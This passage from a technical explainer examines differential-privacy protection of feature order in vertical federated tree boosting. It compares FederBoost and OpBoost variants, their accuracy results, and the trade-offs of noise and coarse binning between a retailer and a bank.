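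The guarantee also covers only one value at a time. If the retailer has ten features and uses ε = 4 for each, the guarantee for a customer's whole record weakens to ε = 40. This matters most when several features rank customers in nearly the same order. Spending, store visits and number of purchases may do so, which would give the bank three noisy reports of roughly the same fact.

### Fresh noise for every tree

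The same problem would arise if the retailer drew new noise for each tree. In the four-bin example, the bank could collect the reports on customer 6 and pick the most common bin:

| Independent reports | Chance that the bank picks the right bin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 99% |

The limits add up across reports, so five reports at ε = 2.2 amount to ε = 11, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 59,000. The bank can combine the reports because every customer keeps the same ID. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* identifies this alignment of IDs as one reason vertical training is more exposed than horizontal training.

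Repeated randomised releases expose rare facts especially quickly. If the retailer sent a second, independently randomised list of test-strip buyers, about 12 of the about 15 people on both lists would be real buyers.

FederBoost avoids this within one training run by sending the bins only once. The retailer should also keep the noisy bins and reuse them if the bank wants to retrain. When the data changes, though, new reports are hard to avoid. Ten monthly updates would almost fully expose a customer whose spending stays in the same bin throughout.

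### OpBoost

In FederBoost, when noise moves a customer out of the lowest bin, the customer is as likely to land in the highest bin as in the next one up. Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue in *OpBoost* that this destroys more of the order than necessary, because people care less about hiding large differences than small ones. An employee may not mind others knowing that the boss earns more, but may not want to be ranked against colleagues.

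Their guarantee therefore depends on how far apart two values are. If they are t steps apart, the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(tε).

The retailer first puts every feature on a common scale of whole numbers from L to R:

x′ = ⌈ L + (R − L)(x − lowest)/(highest − lowest) ⌉

The model-training tests used a scale of 1 to 10. If spending ranges from 0 to 1,000, customer 6, who spent 600, and customer 4, who spent 650, both get a 7. The bank can then no longer tell their spending apart, even before the retailer adds noise.

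The basic method, Global-map, then replaces the value x with a value i on the same scale, with a probability proportional to

e^(−|x − i|ε/2)

Nearby values are the most likely. Applied to the retailer's four bins with ε = 2.2, it would treat customer 6 like this:

| Bin reported for customer 6 | FederBoost | Global-map |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 19% |
| Second (true) | 75% | 56% |
| Third | 8% | 19% |
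| Fourth | 8% | 6% |

Global-map makes neighbouring bins harder to tell apart than FederBoost does. A report is at most 3.6 times as likely from one bin as from the next, compared with 9 times in FederBoost. But a report can be 27 times as likely from one end of the scale as from the other, while FederBoost's limit is still 9.

The retailer replaces the noisy values with their ranks and sends the ranks to the bank, which trains the trees alone. Afterwards, the bank sends back the ranks of the cuts it chose and receives the corresponding noisy values. The bank therefore learns approximate thresholds, which SecureBoost hides from it. In return, the retailer can go offline, and the bank can score new customers by itself if it has their values or noisy versions of them.

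There are two variants. Adj-map divides the scale into partitions of θ values each. It randomly picks a partition, usually a nearby one, and then a value within it. With separate settings for the two steps, ε_prt and ε_ner, the limit becomes

e^(⌈t/θ⌉ε_prt + θε_ner)

This lets the retailer use more of its privacy budget to keep customers in the right partition and less to preserve their order within it. Local-map never moves a customer out of their true partition, so it protects only the order within each partition.

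### What OpBoost's accuracy figures show

With ε = 1 and values five steps apart on a ten-point scale, the paper's formulas imply that Global-map keeps the order at least 86% of the time and FederBoost's method 52%. But the two guarantees differ, because at that distance Global-map's limit is a factor of e⁵, or 148, while FederBoost's is still 2.7. Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the two kinds of method under the same guarantee.

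Their largest test was a regression task on 293,600 industrial records, with 80 trees and partitions of two values. They compared their method with Piecewise, a standard way to randomise numbers under ordinary local differential privacy. The table shows each model's mean squared error as a multiple of the unprotected model's.

| Method | ε = 0.64 | ε = 1.28 | ε = 2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-map | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
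| Adj-map, favouring the right partition | 5.12 | 4.30 | 1.02 |
| Global-map | 5.27 | 4.79 | 1.00 |
| Piecewise | 5.77 | 6.15 | 6.15 |

Global-map matches the unprotected model only at ε = 2.56. At that setting, a customer whose true value is in the middle of the ten-point scale keeps that value 57% of the time and gets a value within one step of it 88% of the time. The paper recommends an ε below 1, or even 0.1, in practice, but at 0.64 the error is already five times as large as at 2.56.

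Local-map does well at every setting, and its error hardly depends on ε. This suggests that the noise within each pair of values makes almost no difference and that the partitions alone, which Local-map reveals exactly, are enough to train the model. A ten-point scale has five partitions of two values each. If each partition holds the same number of customers, the bank can order 80% of all pairs of customers with certainty.

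The paper also reports 60% accuracy at ε = 0.08, compared with 87% without protection and about 10% for ordinary local differential privacy. Judging by the dataset descriptions, this must be the handwritten-digit task, where guessing among the ten digits would score about 10%. The paper doesn't specify which variant scored 60%. It was probably Local-map, which had a clear advantage at low values of ε, and in that case the seemingly strict limit of ε = 0.08 applied only within partitions.

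Another test, on census data, shows little about how much noise reduces a model's performance. Only four of the 14 features were noisy. Also, more than 75% of the people belong to one class, so a model can score well by nearly always predicting that class.

Noise also makes the retailer's features less useful to the bank. Li, Hu and colleagues found that at lower values of ε the model used fewer of the passive party's thresholds, probably because it relied more on the label holder's own features. Qian and colleagues add that when several passive parties use noise, the number of parties affects accuracy, but with encryption it does not. They also tested both designs with 50 bins on four public datasets, and accuracy rose as the noise decreased.

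### Fewer bins

Reducing the number of bins protects feature order even without noise, but it also leaves the model fewer thresholds to choose from.

The loss of accuracy from coarser bins can be small. Without noise, FederBoost performed best in vertical training with 14 to 16 bins, coming within 0.4 points of XGBoost on pooled data. Local-map's results suggest that even five groups may sometimes be enough.

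With coarser bins, the retailer may put a boundary in the wrong place because it has to choose without knowing who defaulted. If it used only two bins, with a boundary at 600, the gain at the root would stay at 2.25. A boundary at 500 would put customer 6 among the high spenders and reduce the gain to 1.35.

Coarse bins hide small differences but not large ones. With 16 equally full bins, the bank can still order about 94% of pairs of people, and it can be certain of every position it receives. Merging bins doesn't protect a yes-or-no feature, which has only two bins to begin with, or defend against a reverse sum attack that gives each person a separate tag.

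Coarser bins can also weaken the protection that noise gives. FederBoost spreads the customers it moves over all the other bins, so fewer bins mean less noise at the same ε. At ε = 4, the bank can tell which half of the ranking a customer is in with 81% certainty if there are 32 bins, 97% if there are four and 98% if there are two. A retailer that merges its bins should therefore lower ε as well.

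### Does noise protect the value of the column?

Weng and colleagues object that differential privacy cannot protect the order of a whole dataset. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* similarly argues that, in an attack on logistic regression, an attacker who obtains only a noisy copy of the data can still train an equivalent model on it.

The objection is wrong about individual customers, because with 16 bins and ε = 1 the bank would guess a given customer's bin correctly only 15% of the time, whatever method it used to analyze the message. But it is right about the column's commercial value, since differential privacy is designed to let people learn general patterns.

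For example, suppose 22% of 150,000 customers default, but only 10% of those in the lowest spending bin do. At ε = 1, the noisy version of that bin would have a default rate of about 20.8%. The bin contains over 9,000 people, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large from the overall 22%. The bank knows how the noise works, so it can also correct for it and estimate the bin's true rate at roughly 10%.

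If the noise is low enough to keep the joint model accurate, the bank can therefore use the noisy column in other models too. Tian and colleagues list reuse as an advantage because the bank can retrain with different settings without further communication. A retailer that wants to be paid for each use would need a contract that limits what the bank may do with the bins, or a protocol such as Guard-GBDT that never gives the bank a readable copy.
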